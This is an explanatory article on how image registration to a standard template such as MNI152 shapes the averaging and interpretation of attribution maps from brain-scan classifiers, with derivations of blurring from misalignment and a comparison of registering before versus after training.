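# Aligning images before pixel-level explanation: what registration does to attribution maps

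## What are attribution maps and image registration?

An attribution map gives each pixel of an image a score for how much it contributed to a machine-learning model's output. Image registration means finding a spatial transformation that aligns one image with another, so that the same coordinates fall on the same part of the object in both. The two techniques come from different fields, but they are used together when somebody wants to average or compare the attribution maps of many images, or identify which part of the object has high scores. Many of the best-documented examples come from brain imaging, where this need arose early.

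In *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions*, Böhle, Eitel and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to tell the brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease from those of healthy people. They used 969 magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans of 193 patients and 151 healthy people from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, a large research collection. Their network is a classifier, a function that takes in an image and returns a score for each possible label, here "Alzheimer's disease" and "healthy". It correctly labeled 88 percent of scans from people outside the training data.

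A doctor who sees only a score can't tell what in the scan it was based on. Alzheimer's disease destroys cells mainly in the medial temporal lobe, which contains the hippocampus, a structure that memory depends on, so a doctor would want to know whether the score rested on shrinkage there or on something else. Böhle and colleagues therefore computed an attribution map for each test scan. A brain scan is a three-dimensional image, and its pixels are called voxels. In their data each voxel was a one-millimetre cube, and the map gave each voxel its own score. They averaged the maps over patients and over healthy people, and added up the scores inside each named region of the brain. The raw sums mostly followed the size of the region. After they divided each sum by the average for healthy people, areas of the temporal lobe, including the hippocampus and the amygdala, ranked highest.

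Averaging attribution maps over people and summing them over regions both require a given voxel, say the one at coordinates (60, 110, 50), to lie in the same structure in every head. Heads differ in size, shape and tilt in the scanner, so Böhle and colleagues registered every scan to a standard brain before they trained the network. Their reasons were to roughly align the scans across people, to help the network extract more robust features, and to analyse the maps in a common space. Because registration comes before training, a choice made for the sake of the maps can also change the classifier.

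Later studies kept this design and varied its parts. Leonardsen, Persson and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing personalized characterizations of structural brain aberrations in patients with dementia*, trained their model on scans from 854 patients with various dementias and an equal number of matched controls. Their averaged map scored highest in the nucleus accumbens, the amygdala and the parahippocampal gyrus. Martin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Neuroimaging‐Based Dementia Diagnosis*, applied eleven attribution methods to Alzheimer's classifiers that reached a balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on patients and on controls) of 81 percent. They used a simpler type of registration than Böhle and colleagues and, unlike them, left the skull in the images.

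### How an attribution map gets its scores

Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues (2022) chose the term "attribution map" in *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* because other authors call the same thing a saliency map, heat map or interpretation map. "Relevance map" is also common. Methods for computing these maps fall into a few families.

The simplest takes a gradient. For every voxel it computes the derivative of the output $o_c$ for class $c$ with respect to the brightness of that voxel, at the image $X_0$ in question:

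$$S_c = \left.\frac{\partial o_c}{\partial X}\right|_{X = X_0}$$

A large value in a gradient map means that a slight change in brightness at that voxel would change the output substantially. Gradient maps tend to look grainy because voxels of similar brightness can have very different derivatives. Munroe, da Silva and colleagues (2024) describe a remedy called SmoothGrad in *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*. It makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, computes a gradient map for each noisy copy and averages the maps.

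Guided backpropagation also works back from the output to the image layer by layer. An ordinary gradient stops at a ReLU (a unit that passes on positive values and turns negative ones into zero) if the ReLU's input was negative. Guided backpropagation also discards any negative gradient that reaches a ReLU, which gives a cleaner picture but can mislead. Munroe and colleagues cite an analysis in which these maps did not depend on the network's higher layers, an early sign that attribution methods differ in accuracy.

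Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score itself and shares it out. Each unit hands its relevance $R_j$ back to the units that fed it, in proportion to what each of them contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{k} a_{k} w_{kj}}\, R_j$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of its connection to unit $j$. If a unit has a relevance of 0.9 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, the inputs receive 0.6 and 0.3. Total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so in principle the scores in the map add up to the output. Böhle and colleagues used a variant that counts only positive contributions. Deep Taylor decomposition derives its sharing rule from a first-order Taylor expansion of each unit around a nearby reference point. For ReLU layers, the usual reference point gives the same positive-only rule, and one can treat the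 method as a special case of LRP.

A gradient shows which changes to the image would move the score, whereas LRP breaks the score down into contributions from parts of the image. The difference is visible in the results of Böhle and colleagues, who ran both LRP and guided backpropagation on one network. Among correctly labelled patients, those with a smaller hippocampus had more LRP relevance there (a correlation of −0.56). With guided backpropagation, they found no significant correlation.

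Grad-CAM works at a coarser scale. It takes the feature maps of a late convolutional layer, small images that each record where the network detected some pattern. It weights each map by its average gradient, adds them up, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the input. Because pooling layers shrink the feature maps, one cell can cover a large block of the input. In a network with Böhle and colleagues' layout and non-overlapping pooling windows, one cell of the last convolutional layer would span 12 millimetres of brain.

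Perturbation methods use only the network's inputs and outputs. The simplest, occlusion, covers one patch of the image, records how far the output falls, then moves the patch and repeats. It works with any model, but it is slow, and the map depends on the size of the patch and what fills it. A scan with a grey cube in it is also unlike anything in the training data, so the output may fall because the image is unusual, regardless of what the cube covers. A related method, LIME, switches groups of neighbouring pixels on and off at random and fits a simple linear model to the outputs.

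Every attribution method produces a map on the grid of the input image, although the map may first need to be enlarged to fit it. Any anatomical meaning a voxel's score has depends on the position of the head in that image.

### The standard brain

Registration aligns all scans to a reference image called the template. The most common template for the human brain is MNI152, an average of the scans of 152 healthy adults, named after the Montreal Neurological Institute. Many papers call it ICBM152, after the International Consortium for Brain Mapping. Coordinates on the original scan are in native space, and coordinates on the template are in template space.

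MNI152 replaced a paper atlas that Jean Talairach and Pierre Tournoux published in 1988. The atlas contained drawings of the brain of one woman, who had died at 60, and a coordinate system whose origin is the anterior commissure, a small bundle of fibres that is easy to find on a scan. For years researchers reported their findings in Talairach coordinates. But one elderly brain is not typical of other people's, and there was no MRI scan of it, so software had no image to match new scans against. The Montreal group instead averaged scans of living people. It first aligned 305 scans using Talairach's landmarks, then aligned 152 better scans to that average. SPM and FSL, two free software packages that much of the field already used, supplied the new average as their standard template, and most users adopted it. MNI coordinates are derived from Talairach's, but the MNI brain is larger, and the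 same coordinates can refer to different places in the two systems.

The average of the 152 scans is sharp only where the scans agree, so its appearance depends on how they were aligned. The early version used linear registration and is blurry towards the surface of the brain. Versions from 2009 used nonlinear registration and show the folds of the cortex much better; Böhle and colleagues registered to one of these. *Quantifying the Resolution of a Template after Image Registration* (2024) tested the effect of registration by aligning a set of brains and averaging them. After linear registration, the average was sharpest around the putamen and the thalamus, near the centre, and alignment was poor around the lateral ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces inside the brain.

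### One scan on its way to the template

When a new scan arrives in native space, software first removes anything that would interfere with the matching. Mirhakimi (2025), in *Numerical Uncertainty in Linear Registration*, used one program from the FSL package to remove the neck and another, BET, to remove the skull. Removing everything but the brain is called skull stripping. The tool that *TRAECR* (2025) presents strips both the scan and the template, so that brain is matched to brain. Skull stripping also matters for classification. Tinauer, Heber and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable brain disease classification and relevance-guided deep learning*, computed deep Taylor maps for an Alzheimer's classifier and found that image features outside the brain were crucial to its output.

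Next, the program measures how well the two images match. Correlation is one similarity measure, and it is high when bright voxels in one image lie on bright voxels in the other. Many programs compute it in a small window around each voxel so that gradual changes in brightness across the scan don't distort the result. Mutual information is a less strict measure. It is high when the brightness at a point in one image predicts the brightness at the same point in the other, even if tissue that is dark in the first is bright in the second. This makes it suitable for images from different kinds of scanner.

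The program then looks for the transformation that gives the best match. Gopinath, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Registration by Regression (RbR)*, describe the classical form of the problem as a cost with two parts. For a template $F$ and a scan $M$ it reads

$$\hat{T} = \arg\min_T \; D(F,\, M \circ T) + \lambda\, R(T)$$

where $T$ takes each point of the template to a point in the scan, and $D$ is the mismatch between the template and the transformed scan. $R$, the regulariser, is a penalty on contorted transformations, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Without the penalty a flexible program could shuffle voxels about until the brightness matched everywhere and the anatomy nowhere.

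The search usually starts with rigid transformations and moves to more flexible ones. A rigid transformation has six parameters and can only shift and rotate the head, with three parameters for each. An affine transformation can also scale and shear the head along three axes, which brings the total to twelve. It has the form $T(x) = Ax + t$, with nine numbers in the matrix $A$ and three in the shift $t$. Rigid and affine registration are called linear because one formula applies to the whole image. They can correct a head's size and orientation, but they cannot widen a ventricle without also changing its surroundings.

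Nonlinear registration gives each point $x$ its own displacement, $u(x)$, so that $\varphi(x) = x + u(x)$. Together, these displacements form the deformation field. On the one-millimetre grid of the 2009 template, which has about 8.5 million voxels, the field holds more than 25 million numbers, compared with twelve for the affine step. Many programs store it more compactly, for instance as values on a coarse lattice of control points. Most pipelines run the stages one after another. For example, *A Structured Review and Quantitative Profiling of Public Brain MRI Datasets* (2025) used a rigid, then an affine, then a nonlinear stage to bring scans to MNI152. By the nonlinear stage, only small misalignments remain, so the registration is less likely to match the wrong folds.

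Once the program has the transformation, it fills the template's grid by finding the point in the scan that matches each template voxel. That point nearly always falls between the scan's voxels, so the program interpolates, commonly by taking a weighted average of the eight neighbours. This blurs the scan slightly. For region labels, the program copies the nearest label instead, because a point between region 4 and region 8 does not belong to region 6.

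The deformation field is worth keeping, because it records how the person's brain differed from the template. Its Jacobian determinant,

$$J(x) = \det\left(I + \nabla u(x)\right),$$

gives the local change of volume. A value of 0.8 means that the tissue around $x$ filled only 80 percent of the space in the scan that it fills in the template, and that registration swelled it by a quarter to make it fit. If the tissue is a patient's hippocampus, the shrinkage has moved out of the image and into the field, one of several ways in which registration can leave traces of its own. A determinant of zero or less is a sign of an error: the field has folded over on itself, as no real anatomy could. *Evaluating the Impact of Nonlinear Registration on Longitudinal PET Analysis* (2026) put this to use in a study of rats and mice or similar rodents after stroke. Nonlinear registration had changed the group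 results, and since the determinants stayed well away from zero, folding was an unlikely cause.

An atlas divides the template into regions and is stored as an image in which each voxel holds a region number. Once a scan is in template space, any attribution map that a network produces from it is too, so researchers can identify the region of a high score by looking up the same voxel in the atlas. Böhle and colleagues used the Neuromorphometrics atlas, which comes with SPM. The *TRAECR* tool can instead transform the atlas to match the scan, leaving the scan in native space.

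Registration can fail, so people still check the results by eye. Mirhakimi inspected the outer edge of the brain and the positions of the ventricles, corpus callosum, cerebellum, brainstem and other structures in every registered image, then marked each image as passed or failed.

### The programs, old and new

Much of the published work uses one of three packages. FSL, from Oxford, includes FLIRT for linear registration and FNIRT for nonlinear registration. SPM, from University College London, includes DARTEL, which builds a template from the group under study. ANTs is best known for SyN (symmetric normalisation), which treats two images equally by deforming both towards a midpoint. Svejda, Elmitwally and colleagues (2024), in *NRAAF*, compared these three and a fourth package, AFNI, on functional brain scans of 815 young adults. They advise choosing a package to suit the study, such as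 ANTs for precision or FSL for many kinds of data.

All of these methods solve the matching problem afresh for each pair of images, which takes time. Since 2017 researchers have trained neural networks to do it in one pass. The early networks were trained to reproduce the deformation fields of classical programs. Later ones are trained without such examples, on pairs of scans, to minimise the same objective function as a classical program. Gopinath and colleagues instead trained a network to predict the atlas coordinates of every voxel in a scan. A short calculation then fits an affine or nonlinear transformation to the predictions.

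*Beyond the LUMIR challenge* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the LUMIR challenge, the widest recent comparison of registration methods. Entrants could train on 3,384 unlabelled brain scans, and the organisers tested 21 methods on 590 others. Learned methods took the first ten places. The winning method, by Joel Honkamaa and Pekka Marttinen, took 52 seconds per pair of scans on an ordinary processor, while ANTs SyN took 989 seconds and came twentieth. VoxelMorph, the 2019 learned method that many later papers start from, took four seconds and came last, with folds in about one percent of the brain volume, whereas ANTs SyN produced no folds.

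The ranking comes from scans that had all gone through skull stripping, affine registration and resampling to one-millimetre voxels, like the training data. Chen and colleagues warn that learned methods can do much worse on scans prepared differently, which may be why the older programs are still used. *Is Deformable Image Registration Ready for Brain Metastasis Reirradiation Dose Accumulation?* (2026) tested learned methods (VoxelMorph, TransMorph, VFA, SITReg and uniGradICON) alongside ANTs SyN and FireANTs, which runs the classical search faster on graphics processors. ANTs has also become faster. *Certified folding-free deformable image registration* (2026) reports 188 seconds per pair for a current version, though on different hardware from the LUMIR test.

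### How much misalignment remains

No registration program aligns two brains exactly, and the residual misalignment limits how finely anyone can read an average of many maps. This misalignment is hard to measure. The usual measure is the Dice score, which compares a region in the registered scan with the same region in the target. It is twice the shared volume divided by the sum of the two volumes, so 1 is a perfect match. Large regions can overlap well while points inside them are off by several millimetres. *Benchmarking Intra-Patient 3D Deformable Multimodal Image Registration* (2026) reports results on artificially deformed scans, for which the true deformation was known. The learned method with the best overlap, at 77 percent, still had an error of 81 percent against the true deformation field.

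A more direct test uses landmarks. Trained people mark the same 32 small, recognisable points on each scan and on the template. The error is the distance in millimetres between matching points after registration. *Magnetic resonance imaging datasets with anatomical fiducials for quality control and registration* recommends such points because overlap scores on large structures can miss small shifts.

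In *Application of the anatomical fiducials framework to a clinical dataset*, Abbass, Gilmore and colleagues (2021) had five people mark anatomical fiducials on the scans of 39 patients with Parkinson's disease. The mean error was 4.15 millimetres after linear registration to MNI152 and 3.34 millimetres after nonlinear registration. Part of this error came from inconsistent marking, since the five people's placements on the original scans differed from their group average by 1.57 millimetres. When the researchers averaged the five placements first, the mean error after nonlinear registration fell to 2.82 millimetres.

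The LUMIR figures are close to these, although they come from registering one person's brain to another's. With affine alignment alone, matching landmarks were 4.38 millimetres apart. The best nonlinear methods reduced this to about 3.1 millimetres, and ANTs SyN to 3.48. The classical program deedsBCV had the lowest Dice overlap score of all 21 methods but the third-best landmark error, so an overall ranking based largely on overlap is a poor guide when the position of single voxels matters.

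Nonlinear registration removes between a fifth and a third of the error that linear registration leaves, which is less than the sharpness of nonlinearly registered scans would suggest. An error of three millimetres, or three voxels on the usual grid, matters little for a whole lobe. But the cortex is only about two to four millimetres thick, so a template voxel in the middle of it may correspond to white matter or fluid in another person.

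The error also varies across the brain. *The impact of localization and registration accuracy* (Abbass, Taha and colleagues, 2025) measured it in 24 patients after nonlinear registration to MNI space. The median over all landmarks was 3.09 millimetres, but it ranged from 1.49 at a groove on the back of the midbrain to 6.85 at the rear horn of the right ventricle. Error was smallest at points deep in the brain and near the midline, and largest around the ventricles and towards the outside. A peak in an averaged attribution map can therefore be located more accurately in the midbrain than beside a ventricle, even when the two peaks look equally sharp.

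## Why does a pixel position lose its meaning when images are not aligned?

How much misalignment matters depends on how someone uses an attribution map. Someone viewing a single map over a familiar image doesn't need registration. Someone who can't identify the parts of the image needs an atlas or an expert. Averaging many maps, or summarising them pixel by pixel in some other way, requires aligned images, because only the coordinates connect one map to the next.

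### Reading a single map

Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a classifier on photographs of wolves in snow and huskies without snow. It then labelled a husky in snow as a wolf, and the high scores in the attribution map were in the snow around the dog. A viewer can see this by laying the map over the photograph, wherever the dog stands, because the photograph shows what each pixel depicts. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) adds that a single test image can be enough to expose a fault, such as a horse classifier's reliance on a copyright tag.

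People can still misjudge a single map, for reasons unrelated to alignment. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) asked people whether the high scores covered the object in the image, and expected that when the overlap was ambiguous, their answers would depend on how the map was drawn. In a study that Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues review, radiologists graded Grad-CAM maps of brain scans with bleeding. They marked a map incorrect if it missed any bleed, although the model needed to find only one to label the scan correctly.

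*Global explainability in aligned image modalities* (Engelmann, Storkey and Bernabeu, 2021) uses ultra-widefield photographs of the retina, which cover 200 degrees of the eye, compared with 30 to 60 for an ordinary retinal photograph. The technique is new enough that optometrists, and even eye doctors, may not know it well. Someone unfamiliar with these images can see that a patch has a high score but doesn't know what the patch is. Registering the image to a labelled template identifies the patch without using anyone else's image. Some faults are visible without labels, such as high scores on the empty background outside the organ.

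### How averaging blurs a pattern

Nobody can inspect a map for each of 100,000 images, and Engelmann and colleagues warn that people who look at only a few tend to find what they expected. This is why researchers want a group map, which summarizes the maps of many images. Engelmann and colleagues call a type of image an aligned image modality if each pixel position shows the same relative part of the object in every sample. Ordinary photographs rarely meet this condition. Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026) write in *MorphoSHAP* that "Pixels from different images have no direct correspondence". *Less is More* (2024) gives the example of two maps that both highlight the white wing patch of a bird. If the birds face different ways, the high scores have different coordinates, and a pixel-by-pixel comparison would show little in common. The average at one pixel may then combine scores for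 a wing, a branch and the sky without describing any of them.

The damage is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose that every map contains the same pattern $f$, moved by a random shift $\tau$ with probability density $g$. Bigot and Gadat (2010), in *A deconvolution approach to estimation of a common shape*, treat this problem for noisy curves. The expected average is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[f(x-\tau)\right] = \int f(x-\tau)\, g(\tau)\, d\tau = (f * g)(x),$$

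the convolution of the pattern with the distribution of shifts. In effect, every point of the pattern spreads out into a small copy of that distribution, and the copies add up. Collecting more maps reduces the random noise, but the average then settles on the blurred pattern.

If a structure five pixels wide has a score of 1 on a background of 0 and occupies 21 neighbouring positions equally often, a pixel in the middle of the range lies on the structure in 5 of 21 images. Its average score is therefore 5/21, or about 0.24. The average scores are spread over 25 pixels, and the middle 17 are equal, so no peak shows where the structure usually lies. The scores still add up to 5, so the sum over a region containing all 25 pixels is unchanged. This is one reason why misalignment affects totals for large regions less than scores for single pixels. The loss is greater with more dimensions. For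 a five-by-five square that moves over 21 positions in both directions, the average score of a middle pixel falls to (5/21)², or about 0.06.

Shifts in real data are more likely to cluster around a central position. If the pattern is a Gaussian bump with standard deviation $s$, and the shifts are Gaussian with standard deviation $d$ along each axis, the average is a wider Gaussian. In $n$ dimensions its peak is the original peak multiplied by

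$$\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+d^2}}\right)^{n}.$$

With $s = 2$ mm and $d = 4$ mm, the factor is 0.45 per dimension, so about 9 percent of the peak remains in a three-dimensional scan. If registration cuts $d$ to 1 mm, about 72 percent remains. Actual registration falls between these cases. Nonlinear registration leaves a mean landmark error of about 3 mm, which corresponds to a $d$ of 1.9 mm if errors are Gaussian and equal in all directions. At that $d$, a little under 40 percent of the peak remains.

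The blur weakens fine detail most. With $d = 4$ mm, a ripple that repeats every ten millimetres keeps 4 percent of its height, compared with 82 percent when $d = 1$ mm. Bigot and Gadat show that dividing each frequency component by the factor that shrank it partly undoes the blur. This also magnifies the noise, and the faster the factors shrink as detail gets finer, the more slowly the estimate improves with additional samples. In the example with 21 equally likely positions, stripes that repeat every seven pixels average out to a uniform grey, so this method cannot restore them.

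The calculation assumes that all maps are copies of one pattern. Real maps also differ in shape and strength, so the calculation gives only the loss that comes from position.

### Comparing two group maps

Because the blur lowers the peak, two groups can have different average maps even when their individual maps are equally strong. Researchers face the same well-known problem when they average electrical recordings of the brain, where signals shift in time. *Measuring Latency Variations in Evoked Potential Components Using a Simple Autocorrelation Technique* simulated a wave 40 milliseconds wide, shifted 30 copies by up to 20 milliseconds either way and averaged them. The average differed from the original wave in both shape and height.

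*Spontaneous Fluctuations in Sensory Processing Predict Within-Subject Reaction Time Variability* reports the effect in real recordings. The average of an early brain response had a peak 36 percent smaller in the trials where people reacted slowest than in the fastest trials. The researchers then simulated trials whose peaks all had the same height, copying only the scatter in timing from the real data. The slow average was still 33 percent smaller, so timing alone could explain nearly all of the difference. *Larger error negativity peak amplitudes for accuracy versus speed instructions* raises the same possibility for a brain response to mistakes, which looks weaker when people have to respond quickly.

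The same could happen when researchers compare attribution maps of patients and healthy people. Suppose everyone's map has an equally high bump with $s = 2$ mm, but the scatter after registration is 2 mm in healthy people and 3 mm in patients, whose brains vary more in shape. The average keeps 35 percent of the peak for the healthy group and 17 percent for the patients. A reader would see a twofold difference in importance, even though the groups differ only in how much the bump's position varies.

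### Scores that cancel and structures that double

Many attribution methods give negative scores to pixels that count against a label. When images are not aligned, positive scores from one can cancel negative scores from another in the average. For example, a structure might have five pixels with a score of +1 next to five with −1, and again have 21 equally likely positions. Each of the twelve pixels in the middle of the range falls on the positive half in five positions and on the negative half in five, so its average score is zero. The average map shows only a weak positive bump at one end of the range and a weak negative one at the other.

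Taking absolute values before averaging prevents this. *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (2026) ranks features using both orders. Averaging first plays down features whose sign varies between samples, while taking absolute values first picks out the most active features whatever their sign. In the ten-pixel example, absolute values would give the middle pixels an average of 10/21, or about 0.48. The structure would be visible again, but it would be just as blurred, and the map would not show which half supported the label. Prabhakaran and colleagues keep the sign by adding up positive and negative evidence separately.

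Researchers sometimes want scores to cancel. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (Hinns and Martens, 2025) averages the scores within each named part of an image, such as a dog's eyes, and only then takes the absolute value, so that parts with noisy, mixed signs rank lower. Those scores all come from the same part of the same image, whereas averaging over unaligned images can cancel scores from unrelated things, such as a mane and a fence.

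Mirror images cause a different error. If half the images show an off-centre structure on the left and half show it on the right, the average contains two copies, each at half strength. This happened to the optic disc, the bright spot where the nerve leaves the eye, when Engelmann and colleagues averaged left and right eyes without flipping one side. In the blur formula, the distribution of shifts has two peaks, and each peak produces one copy.

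### Marks that stay in one place

Watermarks, scanner labels and black borders often appear in the same part of the frame whatever the image shows. Averaging attribution maps from unaligned images blurs the object but leaves the mark sharp, so the group map makes the mark look more important than it is.

Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, averaged LRP maps of ordinary photographs from PASCAL VOC, a public image collection. About 20 percent of its horse pictures had a copyright watermark at the bottom or bottom left. The average horse map for an older type of classifier, which summarises local features without a neural network, was strongest along the bottom and in the bottom left corner. The average horse map for a neural network showed patterns around the centre of the image, where the horses tended to be.

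The older classifier did depend on the watermark. When the researchers edited it out of a horse picture, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they added it to a picture of a sports car, the classifier labelled the car a horse. So the average map pointed to a real fault, but its relative heights can mislead when objects move between images. Suppose a watermark scores 1 in a fifth of the images, always in the same place, while a five-by-five-pixel horse scores 1 in every image but moves evenly over 21 positions horizontally and 21 vertically. The watermark's pixels average 0.20, while the horse adds at most about 0.06 to any pixel's average. The watermark therefore looks more than three times as important, although it appears in far fewer images. To measure the role of the background, Lapuschkin and colleagues compared scores inside and outside a box around the object in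 each photograph, then averaged the ratios. This method doesn't require the photographs to be aligned.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found a similar pattern in chest X-rays. They trained a network that could identify almost perfectly which hospital system an image came from. This ability could mislead a pneumonia detector, because 34 percent of the images from one system showed pneumonia and only about 1 percent of those from another. Averaged over 100 images, the activation maps were especially strong in the corners. Individual maps showed that the network was responding to the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the field of view to mark left or right. The token was not the only evidence, since an average of 36 of the 49 cells in the map's seven-by-seven grid could each identify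 the hospital system with at least 95 percent certainty.

Averaging attribution maps pixel by pixel can hide a mark that changes position between images. Hinns and Martens tested their method by putting watermarks in a random corner of zebra photographs. Averaging their maps this way would leave each corner with about a quarter of the watermark's attribution score, which is easy to miss. Registration can cause the same problem for marks that were fixed. It moves the whole image to align the anatomy, so a label that was always in the same corner of the frame ends up in a different place in each registered image.

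### Spread out or scattered?

An average can also hide how scores are distributed within individual maps. For example, two sets of maps of a 20-pixel region can both average 0.05 at every pixel. In one set, every pixel scores 0.05 in every image. In the other, one pixel scores 1 and the rest score 0, with the high pixel in a different place each time. The classifier uses the whole region in the first case, but relies on a small spot that moves in the second.

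Engelmann and colleagues point out this ambiguity and suggest also computing the variance or interquartile range at each pixel. In the example, the standard deviation is zero in the first set and about 0.22 in the second. The medians also differ, at 0.05 in the first set and 0 in the second.

When images are not aligned, a large variance can mean either that the important part of the object differs from image to image or that the object itself has moved. Registration largely removes the second possibility. The first remains even after perfect registration, because some diseases don't have a fixed location. A detached retina, for example, can occur almost anywhere in the eye.

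### Why linear classifiers need alignment most

So far the classifier has been a given, and only its maps have suffered. For a linear classifier on raw pixels, misalignment damages the classifier as well. It computes

$$z = \sum_{p} w_p x_p + b,$$

where $x_p$ is the brightness of pixel $p$, $w_p$ is that pixel's weight and $b$ is a constant. The gradient map is the same for every image, because it consists of the weights. As Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues note, people usually read such coefficients as the contributions of individual features. But if pixel $p$ shows the hippocampus in one scan and fluid in the next, $w_p$ has to serve for both.

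Better training can't fully solve this. Move an image $x$ through all $P$ positions in the frame, with whatever leaves on one side coming back on the other. Every weight then meets every pixel once, and the average output is

$$\bar{z} = \bar{x} \sum_p w_p + b,$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean brightness of the image. A cross and a ring with equal total brightness therefore receive the same average output. Whatever the weights, the classifier can't put every shifted copy of the cross above a threshold and every copy of the ring below it.

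A convolutional network avoids this by applying the same small set of weights, the kernel, at every position. *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks* (Mori and Weber, 2026) compares such a network with a locally connected one, which processes patches of the same size but has separate weights for each. When the contents of the $P$ positions were uncorrelated, the locally connected network followed the same learning curve exactly $P$ times more slowly, because it had to learn the pattern separately at each position. *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks* (Lahoti, Karp and colleagues, 2024) proves a related result for images of $k$ patches with $d$ values each, where the signal can appear in any patch. A convolutional network needs on the order of $k + d$ training examples, and a locally connected one needs at least on the order of $kd$.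 For $k = d = 100$, that is 200 against 10,000, ignoring constant factors. The advantage can shrink when positions are correlated, as in natural images. Mori and Weber found that the locally connected network could then have the lower error early in training, although the convolutional one had the lower error in the end.

Networks without shared weights can learn to handle shifts if they are trained on enough shifted images. *Learning in the Machine* (2019) removed the weight sharing from a convolutional network and trained it on centred handwritten digits. The network's accuracy was more than 60 percentage points lower on shifted digits than on centred ones. Training on shifted digits as well reduced the gap to 0.2 points. Brain studies seldom have enough scans to rely on this.

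*Towards a common template for neural reinforcement of finger individuation* measured how misalignment affects classifiers that tell from brain activity which finger a person is using. Classifiers trained and tested on the same person were right 94.7 percent of the time. Accuracy fell to 46.0 percent across people whose brains were aligned only by anatomy. Transforming each person's data to the standard brain barely reduced accuracy in itself, since it was still 94.0 percent within one person afterwards. Accuracy fell across people because the same voxel had different functions in different people. Hyperalignment, which matches people's patterns of activity instead of their anatomy, raised accuracy across people to 88.8 percent.

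A convolutional network's tolerance of shifts helps it classify unaligned scans but does not prevent blurring in the group map. If the network can find a shrunken hippocampus anywhere in a scan, the high scores will be wherever the hippocampus is in that scan, so averaging over unaligned scans will blur them, as expected from the formula.

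## Should the images be aligned, or only their attribution maps?

A convolutional network can classify scans that are not aligned, so researchers can choose when to register them. In design A, they register every scan to the template, train the network on the registered images and compute attribution maps from those images. In design B, they train the network and compute the maps in native space, then apply to each map the transformation that registers its scan to the template. Both designs produce maps in template space that can be averaged, but the networks are trained on different versions of the images.

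Böhle and colleagues used design A. Design B is easiest to understand from studies of brain age, in which a network estimates a person's age from a brain scan. An estimate well above the true age is associated with several diseases, so researchers want to know which parts of the scan the estimate is based on.

### How brain-age studies have used the two designs

Taylor, Shock and colleagues (2022) used design A in *Brain Structural Saliency Over The Ages*. They aligned the scans of 656 healthy adults to a standard MNI brain before training, so they could lay the same atlas over every attribution map. For each region, they counted the voxels that ranked in the top one percent of the map and divided the count by the region's volume. With LRP, the ventricles scored high. DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation for a reference image, tended to highlight the surrounding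 tissue instead.

Levakov, Rosenthal and colleagues (2020), in *From a deep learning model back to the brain*, used design B on 10,176 scans from 15 databases. They argue that registration before training takes time, is prone to error and may lose relevant structural information. They still turned every head to the same rough orientation in steps of 90 degrees, stripped the skull, and scaled each brain by a single factor until it filled a standard grid. During training they also randomly rotated the scans by up to 10 degrees and shifted them by up to five voxels. Ten networks, identical except for their random starting weights, together estimated age with a mean error of 3.07 years. Taylor and colleagues' error was 6.55 years, but they had about a twentieth as many training scans, so the difference is not evidence against registration.

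Levakov and colleagues computed a SmoothGrad map for each person, then used a linear transformation to bring it back to the original scan and a nonlinear one to carry it to MNI space. They calculated both transformations from the scans. Next they rescaled every map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, smoothed it, and averaged the maps over people. They took the absolute value only after averaging, so scores of opposite sign could cancel. Finally, they took the median of the ten networks' averages at each voxel. The highest scores were in and around the ventricles and the cisterns, pockets of fluid around the brain.

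Averaging over people made each network's map much more repeatable. The researchers drew a sample of people from each of two separate groups, made a map from each sample and compared the highest-scoring voxels. The Dice score rose from 0.19 with one person per sample to 0.74 with 101, and most of the gain came by 40 to 60 people. But even when each network's map was an average over 100 people, the mean Dice score between two networks was only 0.17, compared with about 0.05 expected by chance. Since two networks of the same design differ this much, a fair comparison of designs A and B needs several networks of each.

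*Towards the Interpretability of Deep Learning Models for Human Neuroimaging* (Hofmann, Beyer and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to such a comparison. The researchers studied 2,016 adults, each with up to three types of MRI scan, and trained two ensembles, sets of networks whose estimates they combined. The first ensemble followed design B. It received whole-brain images in each person's own space, and the researchers warped its LRP maps to MNI152 before testing each voxel across people. (Researchers in Graz likewise transformed the maps of nine models to the template before averaging.) The second ensemble followed design A. For this one, the researchers registered the scans to MNI152 and then divided them into cortex, subcortical structures and cerebellum.

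The mean error was 3.86 years for the first ensemble and 3.37 for the second. Their age estimates correlated at 0.97, and their maps appeared to highlight similar structures on visual inspection. Registration alone may not explain the second ensemble's lower error, since that ensemble also had more networks, which were trained on separate regions. With standard ReLUs, which the researchers used for the LRP maps, the errors were 3.88 and 3.69 years, so the gap shrank by more than half.

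### When the two designs agree

Networks trained on different images can disagree for many reasons, so it helps to start with one fixed network. Let $P$ be a permutation, an operation that only rearranges the pixels. A left-right flip is one, and so is a shift by whole pixels if whatever leaves on one side comes back on the other. Suppose that the output $f$ never changes under this rearrangement:

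$$f(Px) = f(x) \quad \text{for every image } x.$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to $x$ gives, by the chain rule,

$$P^{\mathsf T}\, \nabla f(Px) = \nabla f(x).$$

The transpose of a permutation matrix undoes the permutation, so multiplying both sides by $P$ leaves

$$\nabla f(Px) = P\, \nabla f(x).$$

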